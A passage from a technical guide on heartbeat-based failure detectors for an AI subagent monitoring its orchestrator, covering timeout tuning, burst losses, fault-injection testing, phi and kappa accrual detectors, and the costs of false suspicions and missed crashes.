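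To test this, Dadgar and colleagues ran 100 virtual machines on Azure and overloaded the processors of between 1 and 32 of them for five minutes. With plain SWIM, a single overloaded machine caused some false reports of failure, and with four overloaded, healthy machines made hundreds of false reports about other healthy machines. With Lifeguard, there were no false reports until 16 machines were overloaded, and none from healthy machines until 32 were. The test covered the company's own software and involved no language models.

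The subagent in the example can apply the same idea without joining a group, because it writes to a database throughout the job. If the database stops responding when the heartbeats stop, the fault is most likely in the subagent's own machine or network connection, and the subagent should wait longer before suspecting the orchestrator. If the database still responds, the subagent's machine and connection are probably working, although the route to the orchestrator may be broken.

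The detector should also check whether it has itself been running. If it normally checks the heartbeats every second and finds that its last check was ten minutes ago, it should ignore the silence during that gap and restart the timeout.

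## Setting and testing a fixed timeout

An eventually perfect detector can take an hour to notice a crash and still meet its definition, but a subagent with a 40-minute job will have finished by then. So after choosing a guarantee and a signal, the designer still needs to pick a timeout and a way to judge whether that timeout is any good.

### Three measures

Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, describe a detector's performance with three measures:

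- Detection time runs from the moment the orchestrator crashes to the moment the subagent starts suspecting it for good.
- Time between mistakes runs from the start of one false suspicion to the start of the next.
- Duration of a mistake runs from the start of a false suspicion to the moment the subagent withdraws it.

The first measure applies to runs in which the orchestrator crashes, and the other two to runs in which it does not.

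A detector's accuracy takes two measures: the average duration of a mistake, and the average time from the start of one mistake to the start of the next. The share of time the detector is right is 1 minus the ratio of the first to the second, but that share alone doesn't show how often the detector makes mistakes. Suppose one detector alternates between 12 minutes of trust and 4 minutes of false suspicion, and another between 3 minutes and 1. Each is right 75% of the time, but the second makes four times as many mistakes. If the subagent has to pause and tidy up a half-moved batch after each mistake, the second detector is much worse.

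### A deadline for every heartbeat

A failure detector with a timeout usually restarts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives and suspects a crash if the timer runs out. Chen and colleagues point out two faults in this rule.

Whether a heartbeat counts as late depends partly on how quickly the previous one arrived, because each arrival restarts the timer. Suppose the orchestrator sends heartbeats every 10 seconds, the subagent's timer lasts 12, and heartbeat 51 takes 3 seconds to arrive. If heartbeat 50 took 2 seconds, heartbeat 51 arrives with a second to spare. If heartbeat 50 arrived instantly, the timer runs out a second before heartbeat 51 arrives, and the subagent wrongly suspects a live orchestrator.

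The other fault is that detection can be slow, because an old heartbeat that arrives after a crash makes the subagent withdraw a correct suspicion. If the orchestrator sends heartbeat 108 at 18:00 and then crashes, and the network takes five minutes to deliver the heartbeat, a subagent with a 25-second timer does not permanently suspect the orchestrator until 23:25. The worst-case detection time is the maximum message delay plus the timer, and the maximum delay can be orders of magnitude longer than the average.

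Chen and colleagues' own rule fixes in advance the moment by which each heartbeat must have arrived. It has two settings, the heartbeat interval η and a margin δ:

1. The sender numbers its heartbeats and sends number i at time i × η.
2. The subagent gives heartbeat i a deadline, which is its sending time plus δ.
3. At each deadline, the subagent checks whether it has received that heartbeat or any later one. If so, it trusts the orchestrator until the next deadline. If not, it starts to suspect a crash.
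4. If that heartbeat or a later one arrives before the next deadline, the subagent withdraws the suspicion.

With a margin of 20 seconds, the deadline for heartbeat 108 is 18:20. In the example with the five-minute delay, the subagent suspects a crash at that moment. By 23:00, only a heartbeat sent at 22:40 or later would count, so the subagent ignores the old one and continues to suspect a crash.

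Detection takes at most η + δ. The slowest case is a crash just after a heartbeat leaves. The next heartbeat would have left η later, with its deadline δ after that, and no earlier heartbeat can meet that deadline. The bound holds however the network behaves. Chen and colleagues prove that among all detectors with the same heartbeat interval and the same bound on detection time, theirs is correct for the largest share of the time.

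The rule as stated requires the two machines to have synchronised clocks, because the subagent has to know when each heartbeat was sent. Without synchronised clocks, the subagent can use the arrival times of recent heartbeats to estimate when the next one should arrive, and add the margin to that estimate. Sotoma and Madeira (2003), in *Quality of Service of Failure Detectors in the Presence of Loss Bursts*, report that in Chen and colleagues' simulations, an estimate from only 30 heartbeats worked practically as well as knowing the expected arrival times exactly. In variant A, 30 heartbeats take five minutes.

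### How often the subagent suspects a live orchestrator

A false suspicion starts at the deadline of heartbeat i if the heartbeat before it has arrived, so that the subagent trusted the orchestrator until then, and neither heartbeat i nor any later one has. Let p be the probability that the network loses a heartbeat, and D the delay of one that it delivers. Chen and colleagues derive:

average time between mistakes = η / (q × u)

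Here q = (1 − p) × Pr(D < δ + η) is the probability that the previous heartbeat arrived in time, and u is the probability that no heartbeat that could satisfy the deadline has arrived. The value of u is the product of p + (1 − p) × Pr(D > δ − jη) over every j from 0 up to δ/η rounded up. Each factor is the probability that one heartbeat is either lost or still on its way.

In variant A, η is 10 seconds. Suppose the margin is 20 seconds, the loss rate is 1%, and the delay is negligible. By each heartbeat's deadline, that heartbeat and the next have had time to arrive, but the one after is only just being sent. Then u is 0.01 × 0.01, q is 0.99, and the average time between mistakes is 10 / 0.000099, or about 101,000 seconds. The subagent detects a crash within 30 seconds and falsely suspects a live orchestrator about once every 28 hours, or about once in every 42 jobs of 40 minutes each.

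With a margin of 30 seconds, the subagent detects a crash within 40 seconds and makes a mistake only if three heartbeats in a row go missing. Dividing the heartbeat interval by 0.01 cubed gives a quick estimate of the average time between mistakes, which is ten million seconds, or 116 days. The full formula gives 117 days because q is slightly less than 1. The extra ten seconds of waiting make mistakes a hundred times rarer.

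Most of those ten seconds are unnecessary, though. Chen and colleagues work through an example with the same 1% loss and an average delay of 0.02 seconds, requiring detection within 30 seconds and at most one mistake a month. Their method gives an interval of 9.97 seconds and a margin of 20.03. These settings are close to the ones that produced a mistake every 28 hours, but the third heartbeat now goes out 0.09 seconds before the deadline, which is enough time for about 99% of delivered heartbeats to arrive. The table applies the same idea to a 10-second interval, assuming that a heartbeat arrives within half a second or not at all.

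| Margin | Longest detection time | Heartbeats that must all go missing | Average time between mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 seconds | 20.5 seconds | 2 | 28 hours |
| 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 2 | 28 hours |
| 20.5 seconds | 30.5 seconds | 3 | 117 days |
| 30 seconds | 40 seconds | 3 | 117 days |

A designer should therefore set the margin slightly above a multiple of the interval. When the margin is exactly a multiple, most false suspicions end as soon as the next heartbeat arrives, and they last about a tenth of a second on average. A subagent that waits half a second before acting on a new suspicion would avoid acting on nearly all of them.

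In the journal version of the paper, Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2002) compared their rule with the plain timer in simulations. Aggarwal and Gupta, in *Failure Detectors for Distributed Systems*, give the settings as one heartbeat a second, 1% loss, an average delay of 0.02 seconds and detection limits from 1 to 3.5 seconds. Since the plain timer has no detection limit, the simulated version discarded any heartbeat that took longer than a cutoff of 0.16 or 0.08 seconds. Chen and colleagues' rule was more accurate than both versions, and its time between mistakes matched the formula. Any cutoff hurts the plain timer, because a long one leaves less of the permitted detection time for the timer and a short one discards heartbeats that do arrive, about 1.8% of them at 0.08 seconds.

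### When losses come in bursts

Those simulated losses were independent, as the formula requires. Chen and colleagues note that in practice losses are independent only if heartbeats are far enough apart, and that the spacing needed depends on the system.

Suppose variant A still loses 1% of heartbeats on average, but after one loss the next heartbeat also goes missing half the time. One heartbeat in 200 now starts a burst of losses, so a burst begins every 2,000 seconds on average. Half of the bursts reach a second heartbeat and a quarter reach a third. With a 20-second margin, the subagent makes a mistake every 67 minutes instead of every 28 hours. With a 30-second margin, it makes one every two hours or slightly more, instead of every 117 days. Another ten seconds of margin now only halves the number of mistakes. To get below one a month, the subagent would have to wait until 12 heartbeats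 in a row were missing, and detecting a crash could take two minutes.

A low average loss rate can be even more misleading. If the network fails completely for 60 seconds once a day, it loses six of the day's 8,640 heartbeats, or 0.07%. With that rate and a 30-second margin, the formula gives one mistake in about 950 years. The subagent will actually make one every day with any margin under 60 seconds.

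Sotoma and Madeira used Chen and colleagues' method to choose settings for five detection limits from 1 to 3 seconds, then simulated the detector with bursts of up to 3, 7 or 12 lost heartbeats. The time between mistakes was shorter than required in 6 of the 15 cases at 1% average loss, and in 9 of 15 at 3% loss with longer delays. Their own method accounts for the distribution of burst lengths, using shorter heartbeat intervals and wider margins when bursts are longer. It missed the requirement in two cases at 1% loss and none at 3%. The test was harsh because it made all burst lengths equally likely, which they say is rare in practice. Both methods always met the detection limit in 50 runs per setting with crashes at arbitrary times.

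### Choosing the interval and the margin

Chen and colleagues' method starts from what the task requires: the longest acceptable detection time, the shortest acceptable average time between mistakes and the longest acceptable average duration of a mistake. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Multiply the longest acceptable duration by the probability that a heartbeat arrives within the detection limit. The interval must not exceed the result.
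2. Find the longest interval under that cap for which the formula still gives an acceptable time between mistakes, with the margin equal to the detection limit minus the interval.
3. Use that interval and that margin.

Choosing the longest heartbeat interval that meets the requirements keeps traffic down. When delays are negligible, that interval can be found by hand. Suppose the subagent must detect a crash within 30 seconds and make at most one mistake a year. If three missing heartbeats in a row were enough to cause a mistake, there would be one every 117 days on average, which is too often. It must therefore take four, so the interval has to be just under a quarter of the limit. With heartbeats every 7.4 seconds and a margin of 22.6 seconds, the formula gives about 24 years between mistakes.

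Chen and colleagues give a more cautious version that needs only the loss rate and the mean and variance of the delay, not the full distribution of delays. The subagent can estimate the loss rate by counting gaps in the heartbeat numbers. One job is too short to give good estimates, because at 1% loss only two or three of its 240 heartbeats go missing, and it may well contain no outage. The estimates should come from the logs of many earlier jobs. Chen and colleagues also suggest recalculating the settings from recent heartbeats as the network changes. This can shorten the wait again, unlike a timeout that only grows after each mistake.

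More frequent heartbeats protect against independent losses but do little against bursts, because a 60-second outage drops every heartbeat sent during it. For bursts, the designer should check the logs for outages, decide the longest outage the subagent must tolerate, and set the margin above that. This can conflict with the need to detect crashes quickly. No setting lets the subagent detect every crash within 30 seconds and also ignore every 60-second outage, because the two look the same after 30 seconds.

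Recorded traffic can also replace the formula. Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026), in *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, recorded heartbeats for 24 hours per setting on PlanetLab, a testbed of networked machines. They replayed the recordings through every detector that only listens, so that all of these faced the same delays and losses, and ran the others live. They then picked the most accurate detector for a given limit on detection time. None of the 13 was best everywhere. With a limit of half a second, one that keeps both a short and a long history of arrivals was the most accurate in 12 of 16 combinations of conditions and accuracy measure, but at stricter limits the best detector varied more. A designer can compare margins by replaying heartbeat logs in the same way. However, a 24-hour recording cannot confirm a rate of one mistake in 117 days, and if it contains no outage,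 it will make every margin look safe.

### Killing and freezing the orchestrator

Crashes and long silences are too rare to wait for. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) gives this as a reason for fault injection, which means deliberately causing faults to see what happens. The essential test of a subagent's detector is to kill the orchestrator in some runs and freeze it in others.

Killing and freezing only the orchestrator's process would make the test too easy, because the subagent may be able to tell the two cases apart. When a process dies, its operating system normally closes its network connections, and the subagent may be notified. A frozen process keeps its connections open. To keep the subagent from receiving this notice, the tester should run the orchestrator and its heartbeat program in a virtual machine, then cut the machine's power in some runs and pause it in others. Killing only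 the process is still worth testing separately, to check that the exit notice works and that the heartbeats stop with the orchestrator.

The subagent should log the number and arrival time of each heartbeat and every change between trust and suspicion. The tester records when each fault began and ended, on a clock that agrees with the subagent's. With a 10-second interval, a 20-second margin and a heartbeat program that sends an overdue heartbeat as soon as it wakes, the results should be close to these:

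| Fault | Expected result | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the orchestrator's machine | Suspicion usually after 20 to 30 seconds, 25 on average, and never withdrawn | Detection time |
| Freeze it for 15 seconds | No suspicion | Tolerance of short pauses |
| Freeze it for 25 seconds | Suspicion in about half the runs | Position of the deadlines |
| Freeze it for 60 seconds | Suspicion after 20 to 30 seconds, withdrawn on waking | Duration of a mistake |
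| Drop 10% of heartbeats at random for 24 hours | About 78 false suspicions | Time between mistakes |

The faults should start at random moments. A tester who always kills the machine just after a heartbeat will measure 30 seconds every time, and one who always kills it just before will measure 20. Even one detection time clearly above 30 seconds means that the code has a bug or the subagent was slow, because the bound allows no exceptions. The test uses 10% loss because mistakes would otherwise take very long to appear. At that rate the formula predicts a mistake every 18.5 minutes, so a day is enough to check the code, although the test doesn't measure how often the real network fails.

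Suppose the tester kills the machine at 18:05 in one run and freezes it at 18:05 for a minute in another. In both logs, heartbeat 108 is the last to arrive before the suspicion starts at 18:30. The logs first differ at 19:05, when the frozen machine wakes, a heartbeat arrives and the subagent withdraws its mistaken suspicion after 35 seconds. If the logs differ before 19:05, the subagent is receiving a signal that the designer has not accounted for.

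The subagent's actions must therefore also be the same in both runs up to 19:05, so a fair test cannot require them to differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists separate tests for a delayed agent, where the orchestrator should retry and then escalate, and for a crashed one, where it should reassign the task. These tests work because the simulated crash raises an error that the orchestrator can catch, whereas a subagent that stops hearing from its orchestrator gets no such error. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) also treats a timeout between agents and a delay of about 15 seconds as separate faults, but with a 20-second margin a 15-second delay is too short to raise suspicion, so the freeze test needs longer pauses as well.

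The 60-second freeze can also expose a numbering error. When the program resumes at 19:05, it should send heartbeat 114, which was due at 19:00. If it continues from 108 and sends 109 instead, that heartbeat and all later ones will be 55 seconds behind schedule. A subagent with synchronised clocks would reject them as stale for the rest of the job. One that estimates arrival times from the last 30 heartbeats would recover only at the fourteenth heartbeat after the freeze, more than two minutes after the orchestrator resumed. The sender can avoid this by calculating each number from a clock that keeps running while the machine is paused.

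Finally, the tester should freeze the subagent for ten minutes while the orchestrator keeps running. When the subagent wakes, it should restart its timeout instead of suspecting that the orchestrator has crashed.

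## Grading suspicion instead of declaring a crash

A single timeout gives the subagent the same answer for every purpose. Twenty-five seconds without a heartbeat may be reason enough to send the orchestrator a question, but it is a poor reason to abandon a half-finished job. An accrual failure detector instead outputs a suspicion level, a number that rises the longer the subagent goes without a heartbeat. Each part of the program sets its own threshold for acting on it.

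Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, illustrate the idea with a master program that hands out jobs to workers. When a worker's suspicion level passes a low threshold, the master stops sending it new jobs. At a moderate threshold, it cancels the worker's unfinished jobs and gives them to others, and at a high one it removes the worker from its list. The master can respond in stages because an accrual detector reports the suspicion level and leaves the master to interpret it, whereas an ordinary detector does the interpreting itself and reports only "trust" or "suspect".

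### The formal definition

Défago, Urbán and colleagues (2005), in *Definition and Specification of Accrual Failure Detectors*, define the suspicion level as a function of time that is never negative and changes in multiples of some small fixed amount, ε. They require two properties:

- Accruement: if the orchestrator crashes, there is a point after which the level never falls and rises at least once in every Q queries, for some number Q.
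- Upper bound: if the orchestrator never crashes, the level never exceeds some limit.

Let sl(k) be the level at the subagent's k-th query. Accruement requires numbers K and Q such that, for every k ≥ K, sl(k) ≤ sl(k+1) and sl(k) < sl(k+Q). The subagent does not know K, Q or the upper limit. If it knew the limit, any higher level would prove a crash, and the failure detector would be perfect, which is impossible under partial synchrony.

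The simplest accrual detector outputs the number of seconds since the last heartbeat. After a crash, that number grows forever. Under partial synchrony, it stays below some limit while the orchestrator is alive, because the gaps between heartbeats are limited.

Défago and colleagues prove that detectors with these two properties are equivalent to eventually perfect ones by building each kind from the other. To turn an eventually perfect detector into an accrual detector, the subagent adds ε to the level at each query while the detector suspects the orchestrator, and resets the level to zero when it doesn't. Once the detector stops making mistakes, the level of a crashed orchestrator rises forever and that of a live one stays at zero.

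The opposite conversion uses a threshold that moves:

1. The subagent starts by trusting the orchestrator and takes the current level as its threshold.
2. If the level exceeds the threshold while the subagent trusts the orchestrator, it starts to suspect a crash and raises the threshold to that level.
3. If the level falls while the subagent suspects a crash, or stays the same for more than L queries in a row, the subagent trusts the orchestrator again and raises L by one.

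If the orchestrator is alive, the rising threshold works like a timeout that grows after each mistake, so the false suspicions eventually stop. The last one also ends, because a bounded level cannot keep rising. If the orchestrator has crashed, L eventually exceeds Q. The level then never stays the same long enough to restore trust, so the subagent's next suspicion is permanent.

Défago and colleagues show that accruement must require more than that the level of a crashed orchestrator tend to infinity. Under that weaker requirement, an adversary could hold the level constant whenever the subagent suspects a crash and raise it whenever the subagent trusts the orchestrator. If the subagent settles on suspicion, the level stays bounded, so the orchestrator could still be alive. If it settles on trust, the level tends to infinity, so the orchestrator could have crashed.

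The equivalence also means that an accrual detector needs the same timing assumptions as an eventually perfect one, so a graded output doesn't avoid any of the impossibility results.

### Deriving phi

Sixteen seconds of silence is more surprising from an orchestrator whose heartbeats always arrive 10 seconds apart than from one whose heartbeats are irregular. The phi detector of Hayashibara and colleagues allows for this by comparing the current silence with the orchestrator's own record:

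1. Whenever a heartbeat arrives, the subagent stores the gap since the previous one in a window of fixed size. Once the window is full, each new gap replaces the oldest.
2. The subagent calculates the mean and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the gaps in the window.
3. It assumes that gaps follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with that mean and standard deviation. The chance that a live orchestrator stays silent for longer than t seconds is then 1 − F(t), where F(t) is the proportion of the curve below t.
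4. Phi is minus the base-10 logarithm of that chance, with t set to the time since the last heartbeat.

Each extra point of phi therefore means the silence is ten times rarer. Suppose the gaps in variant A have a mean of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of 2. After 10 seconds, the chance of a longer silence is one half and phi is 0.3. After 16 seconds, three standard deviations above the mean, the chance is 0.00135 and phi is about 2.9. Phi reaches 8, a chance of one in 100 million, at about 21 seconds. With a standard deviation of half a second, phi would reach 8 in less than 13 seconds.

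After 60 seconds, phi is about 137. That figure comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve, because the window contained only ordinary gaps and the subagent had no data on virtual machine pauses or rate limits. Taken literally, it means a live orchestrator would stay silent that long less than once in 10^137 gaps, which no record could be long enough to support. But a live orchestrator does go silent for a minute if its virtual machine pauses for that long, or if its own loop sends the heartbeats and a rate limit holds it up for that long.

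Even a whole job's 240 gaps provide little evidence about events rarer than one in 240, which corresponds to a phi of 2.4. Above that, phi is mostly extrapolation. If the code calculates 1 − F(t) in double-precision arithmetic, the result rounds to zero once phi passes about 16, and the logarithm becomes infinite.

### A week of heartbeats

Hayashibara and colleagues tested the detector on an ordinary internet connection from Switzerland to Japan. For a week in April 2004, one computer sent a heartbeat roughly every 100 milliseconds, 5,845,712 in all, and the other received 5,822,521. About 0.4% were lost, in 814 bursts. The longest burst lasted 1,093 heartbeats, or nearly two minutes.

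They then replayed the recorded arrival times through the phi detector and two others, each with a window of 1,000 gaps. The rate of false suspicions fell sharply as the phi threshold rose from 0.5 to 2, because most late heartbeats arrived before phi reached the threshold. It fell sharply again between 8 and 12, where a single lost heartbeat no longer caused a suspicion, but detection time rose steeply above 10 or 11. Larger windows reduced mistakes across the tested range of 20 to 10,000 gaps, although the gains seemed to level off.

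At the same detection time, phi made slightly fewer mistakes than the adaptive detector of Chen and colleagues when both had to detect crashes quickly, and slightly more when both could take longer. Hayashibara and colleagues caution against giving this difference much weight, since another network might reverse it. They claim only that phi's flexible output doesn't worsen performance. The third detector performed badly, but it was designed for local networks, which seldom lose messages.

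Neither computer failed during the week, so the detection times are estimates based on an assumed crash just after a heartbeat. The conditions were also very different from those of the 40-minute job. At ten heartbeats a second, a window of 1,000 gaps fills in under two minutes, but it would take almost three hours in variant A.

### The same threshold in different software

Cassandra, a database that runs across many machines, uses phi to decide when one machine should treat another as down. In version 4.1 the default threshold is 8, and Apache Cassandra's configuration reference says most users should never need to change it. DataStax's *Failure detection and recovery*, written for an earlier version, recommends 10 or 12 on Amazon's cloud because of network congestion there.

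Cassandra computes phi differently from the original paper. According to *gossip to tcm* (dipach, 2026), a blog post that walks through the source code, Cassandra ignores the standard deviation and assumes that gaps follow an exponential distribution, in which long gaps are much less rare than under a bell curve. Phi is then 0.434 times the silence divided by the mean gap, and it reaches 8 when the silence is 18.4 times the mean. With a 10-second mean, that takes 184 seconds, compared with 21 under the original formula. The post's sample output shows a killed machine marked as down after about 12 seconds, where a one-second mean should give 18, and the post doesn't explain the difference. A designer who adopts a default should measure its detection time.

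Akka, a toolkit for programs spread over several machines, also includes a phi detector, whose settings include a threshold, a sample size, a minimum standard deviation and an acceptable pause, according to Akka's programming reference. For Apache Pekko, a separately maintained fork of Akka, *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* describes one heartbeat a second, a fitted normal curve and a default threshold of 8, with 12 as an option on Amazon's cloud. Hazelcast, another distributed platform, uses a threshold of 10 and the last 200 gaps between heartbeats, according to its own *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*.

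These defaults also depend on what a suspicion leads to. According to Apache Cassandra's *Dynamo*, a machine that suspects another stops sending it reads and tries to reconnect when its heartbeats return. Cassandra never removes the suspect from the group without an operator's instruction, because removal would move data needlessly. A threshold of 8 may suit a reaction this easy to reverse, but that doesn't show that 8 is high enough for a subagent about to abandon its job.

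### Phi is not the probability of a crash

Phi measures how unusual the orchestrator's silence would be if the orchestrator were alive. The likelihood of a crash also depends on how often orchestrators crash, which phi doesn't take into account. Apache Pekko is therefore wrong to describe phi as a value "representing the likelihood that the node is down". dipach makes the same correction.

Hayashibara and colleagues make a subtler version of the mistake in the original paper. They write that the likelihood that a suspicion is mistaken is about 10% with a threshold of 1, about 1% with 2, and about 0.1% with 3. Hazelcast repeats these figures. They are the proportions of a live sender's gaps that would reach each threshold if the curve fits, not the proportions of suspicions that turn out to be false. In the week-long experiment, neither computer crashed, so every suspicion was false, whatever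 the threshold.

In the example, phi reaches 2.9 after 16 seconds of silence. A healthy orchestrator produces a gap at least that long in 0.135% of cases, and a job has about 240 gaps, so such a silence should occur about once in every three jobs with nothing wrong. A phi of 2.9 therefore doesn't mean 99.9% certainty that the orchestrator has crashed, though it is easily misread that way.

### Gaps that do not follow a bell curve

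Real gaps between heartbeats are often far from normally distributed. In the 2004 experiment, they averaged 103.9 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 104.1 milliseconds, although the sender's own intervals had a standard deviation of only 0.19 milliseconds. A normal curve with that mean and standard deviation would put about one gap in six below zero, which is impossible. Assuming heartbeats were sent at the average rate, the five longest bursts of losses account for nearly half of the variance. The detector avoids the worst of this problem by fitting a new curve to each window, but it still can't predict a burst.

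A single lost heartbeat can cause a false suspicion. Suppose the network in variant A loses 1% of heartbeats, the rest leave on schedule, and the standard deviation of 2 seconds comes from varying delays. After one loss, the next heartbeat arrives about 20 seconds after the last one received, and about 27% of the time it takes longer than the 21.2 seconds at which phi reaches 8. With 2.4 losses in an average job, this causes about two false suspicions in every three jobs, whereas the fitted curve predicts one in 32 years. The fitted curve widens once 20-second gaps enter the window, but the subagent still falsely suspects the orchestrator in roughly one job in four or five.

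In variant B, the fit can make the subagent suspect a crash too late or too early. Suppose 19 signals in 20 arrive about 10 seconds after the previous one, and the twentieth arrives after a model turn of 210 seconds. The mean gap is still 20 seconds, but the standard deviation is about 44, so phi takes more than four minutes to reach 8. If the window holds only 30 gaps, though, there is about a one-in-five chance that none of them is long. The subagent then expects gaps of about 10 seconds, and the next long turn raises phi into the thousands.

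Défago and colleagues accept the objection about lost heartbeats, reasoning that late and lost messages usually have different causes, so one curve cannot describe both. To handle both, their kappa detector adds up a contribution from every heartbeat that has not arrived. Each contribution rises from 0, when the heartbeat is not yet due, to 1, when the detector counts it as lost. During a short silence, kappa depends on how late the next heartbeat is. During a long one, it is close to the number of missing heartbeats. They report that earlier experiments showed it copes well with losses.

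The table compares the three scales for a mean gap of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds. For kappa, each heartbeat's contribution follows the same bell curve, centred on the moment that heartbeat is due.

| Silence | Phi, normal curve | Phi, Cassandra's formula | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 16 seconds | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 21.2 seconds | 8.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
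| 30 seconds | 23 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 60 seconds | 137 | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| 184 seconds | About 1,650 | 8.0 | 18 |

Kappa is the easiest of the three to interpret, because a kappa of 5.5 means that five heartbeats are missing and a sixth is due. Hayashibara later built another accrual detector, ACCMOS, for monitoring home networks. In Hayashibara (2010), *Implementation and Performance Evaluation of the ACCMOS Failure Detector*, ACCMOS detected failures reliably and made few mistakes in three network environments.

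### Short histories and sudden changes

The window is empty when the job begins, and after a few heartbeats it can be misleadingly regular. If the first five gaps are 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.0 and 10.0 seconds, the standard deviation is 0.06 and phi reaches 8 after 10.4 seconds, so a heartbeat half a second late counts as a crash. Akka and Hazelcast both set a minimum standard deviation for this reason, which is 100 milliseconds in Hazelcast's example configuration. The minimum also helps with the upper-bound property, because without it a tiny delay from a very regular orchestrator could push phi arbitrarily high.

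Akka treats a connection with no recorded heartbeats as healthy, so without a separate safeguard it would never suspect an orchestrator that crashed before its first heartbeat. In the Akka mailing-list thread *expected-response-after and acceptable-heartbeat-pause*, Nordwall (2015) explained that a separate setting starts the detector if the first heartbeat does not arrive as expected. Cassandra instead starts a new window of heartbeat gaps with one artificial gap, twice the normal interval, according to dipach. A subagent can do better than either by starting with gaps from the logs of earlier jobs.

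A full window has the opposite weakness, because it describes conditions that may have ended. If the orchestrator pauses once for 60 seconds and the subagent keeps the last 100 gaps, that one gap raises the fitted standard deviation from 2 to about 5.4, and phi takes about 41 seconds to reach 8. Detection stays roughly twice as slow until the gap drops out of the window, nearly 17 minutes later. The subagent also gains little tolerance, because a second 60-second pause would still raise phi to about 20. dipach notes that some implementations gradually reduce the weight of old gaps, which shortens the period of slow detection but does not help predict the first pause.

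Apache Pekko recommends handling pauses with a separate margin instead of a higher threshold. If the detector adds a 60-second margin to the mean gap between heartbeats, a 60-second silence leaves phi near zero, and phi reaches 8 after 81 seconds. As with a fixed timeout, tolerating longer outages means detecting crashes more slowly.

### One subagent with three thresholds

Several thresholds help only if they are far enough apart in time. With the normal curve in the example, phi passes 3 after 16 seconds, 8 after 21 and 12 after 24, so a subagent would go from its mildest response to its most drastic in eight seconds. Cassandra's formula spreads the thresholds much further apart. Suppose the subagent uses it with thresholds of 1, 3 and 8, and the last heartbeat arrives at 18:00.

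| Threshold | Silence | Time | What the subagent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 seconds | 18:23 | Asks the orchestrator for a reply |
| 3 | 69 seconds | 19:09 | Finishes the current batch and holds the next |
| 8 | 184 seconds | 21:04 | Saves its progress and stops waiting for direction |

If the orchestrator's machine freezes at 18:00 and the next heartbeat arrives at 19:00, phi peaks at 2.6 and the subagent has only asked a question. If the orchestrator has crashed, the subagent goes through all three steps. It would also go through all three during a five-minute freeze, so it must be able to recover from even the last step.

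Défago and colleagues prove that a detector with a higher threshold suspects a process only when one with a lower threshold does too, so the subagent's cautious steps always come before the drastic ones. The lower threshold also detects crashes at least as fast, and the higher one is at least as likely to trust a live orchestrator at a random moment. But the higher threshold can make more separate mistakes. If the suspicion level wavers, it can cross the high threshold several times while staying above the low one, which counts as several short mistakes instead of one long one. Using the same low level to end every suspicion prevents this, and it rarely happens with phi because each heartbeat brings the level back almost to zero.

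A threshold can also change during the job. Défago and colleagues give the example of a master deciding whether to cancel a silent worker's task, where a mistake wastes more computing time the longer the task has run. A subagent that has moved records for 38 minutes would lose more work by stopping than one that started two minutes ago, so it could require a higher phi before it stops.

With steady heartbeats, the three thresholds in the table are timeouts of 23, 69 and 184 seconds, and a designer could write those directly. Phi becomes useful when the interval between heartbeats changes. If heartbeats start to arrive every 20 seconds, the timeouts gradually double as the window fills with the new gaps. But they also lengthen if the heartbeats slow because the orchestrator is about to fail. Hazelcast keeps a fixed limit on silence alongside phi, 60 seconds in its example, and a subagent needs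 a similar limit, set above its longest normal timeout.

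## Weighing a false suspicion against a missed crash

Whether a subagent should act after 25 seconds of silence or after half an hour depends on how likely a crash is by then and how much harm each kind of mistake would do, neither of which a failure detector measures.

### What a false suspicion costs

Suppose the subagent wrongly concludes, 18 minutes into its job, that the orchestrator has crashed. If it stops, another agent must work out which batches of records it has already moved, and somebody pays for a new subagent to read the task and take over. If it arranges its own replacement while the orchestrator still relies on it, two subagents may move the same records. If it carries on by its own judgement, it may move records that the orchestrator has since set aside for repair.

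METR's *Runbook*, a guide to the research organisation's software for evaluating AI models, describes an expensive series of false suspicions. In one large run, programs short of processor time could not read the models' answers quickly enough. They treated 73,455 of about 297,000 calls as timed out, although the gateway that relayed the calls had logged them as complete. METR still used up the tokens for every discarded answer, and each timeout triggered a retry, which added to the programs' load. Only 37 calls failed because of a real rate limit. The problem went unnoticed for about ten hours on three occasions. An overloaded subagent can falsely suspect its orchestrator in the same way.

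False suspicion can also cause duplicate work. The coding tool Cursor can display a subagent as "Stopped" while it is still working. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Subagent is stuck immediately in Stopped state* advises users not to interrupt the subagent, because that can launch a duplicate and waste tokens.

Putting a machine to sleep can also cause false suspicions. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.143*, a copy of the release notes for Claude Code, lists a fix for a "false-positive worker-stall detection storm" among background agents after the host machine had slept. The notes for the next version, in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.144*, describe finished or stopped sessions that the software permanently recorded as having crashed at startup after they briefly failed to wake. OpenClaw had to stop its automatic session maintenance from deleting runs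 that were still active.

Marcus, a system that assigns tasks to coding agents, tries to limit the harm from false suspicions. According to Marcus' *Resilience and Task Recovery System*, every tool call counts as a sign that the agent is alive. If an agent makes no calls for 75 to 150 seconds, depending on the stage of its task, the system compares the gap with the agent's usual pace and may return the task to the pool. If the agent was only slow, its next progress report restores its claim. In the meantime, though, a second agent could start the same task. The documentation describes the worst case as the task briefly appearing unassigned, but in its own worked example a second agent takes the task five seconds after the first loses it. Had the first agent been alive, both would have been working on it. Marcus gives each agent its own git branch, so they would not overwrite each other's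 files, but branches would not protect a customer database that two subagents were both writing to.

### What a missed crash costs

The harm from a missed crash grows with time. A subagent that keeps running after its orchestrator crashes spends money on model calls, perhaps for a result that nobody will collect. It also follows instructions that nobody can correct. If a person restarts the job with a different plan, the old subagent keeps moving records under the old plan. It also holds resources that other agents may need, such as a table lock, a database connection or a slot under a limit on running agents.

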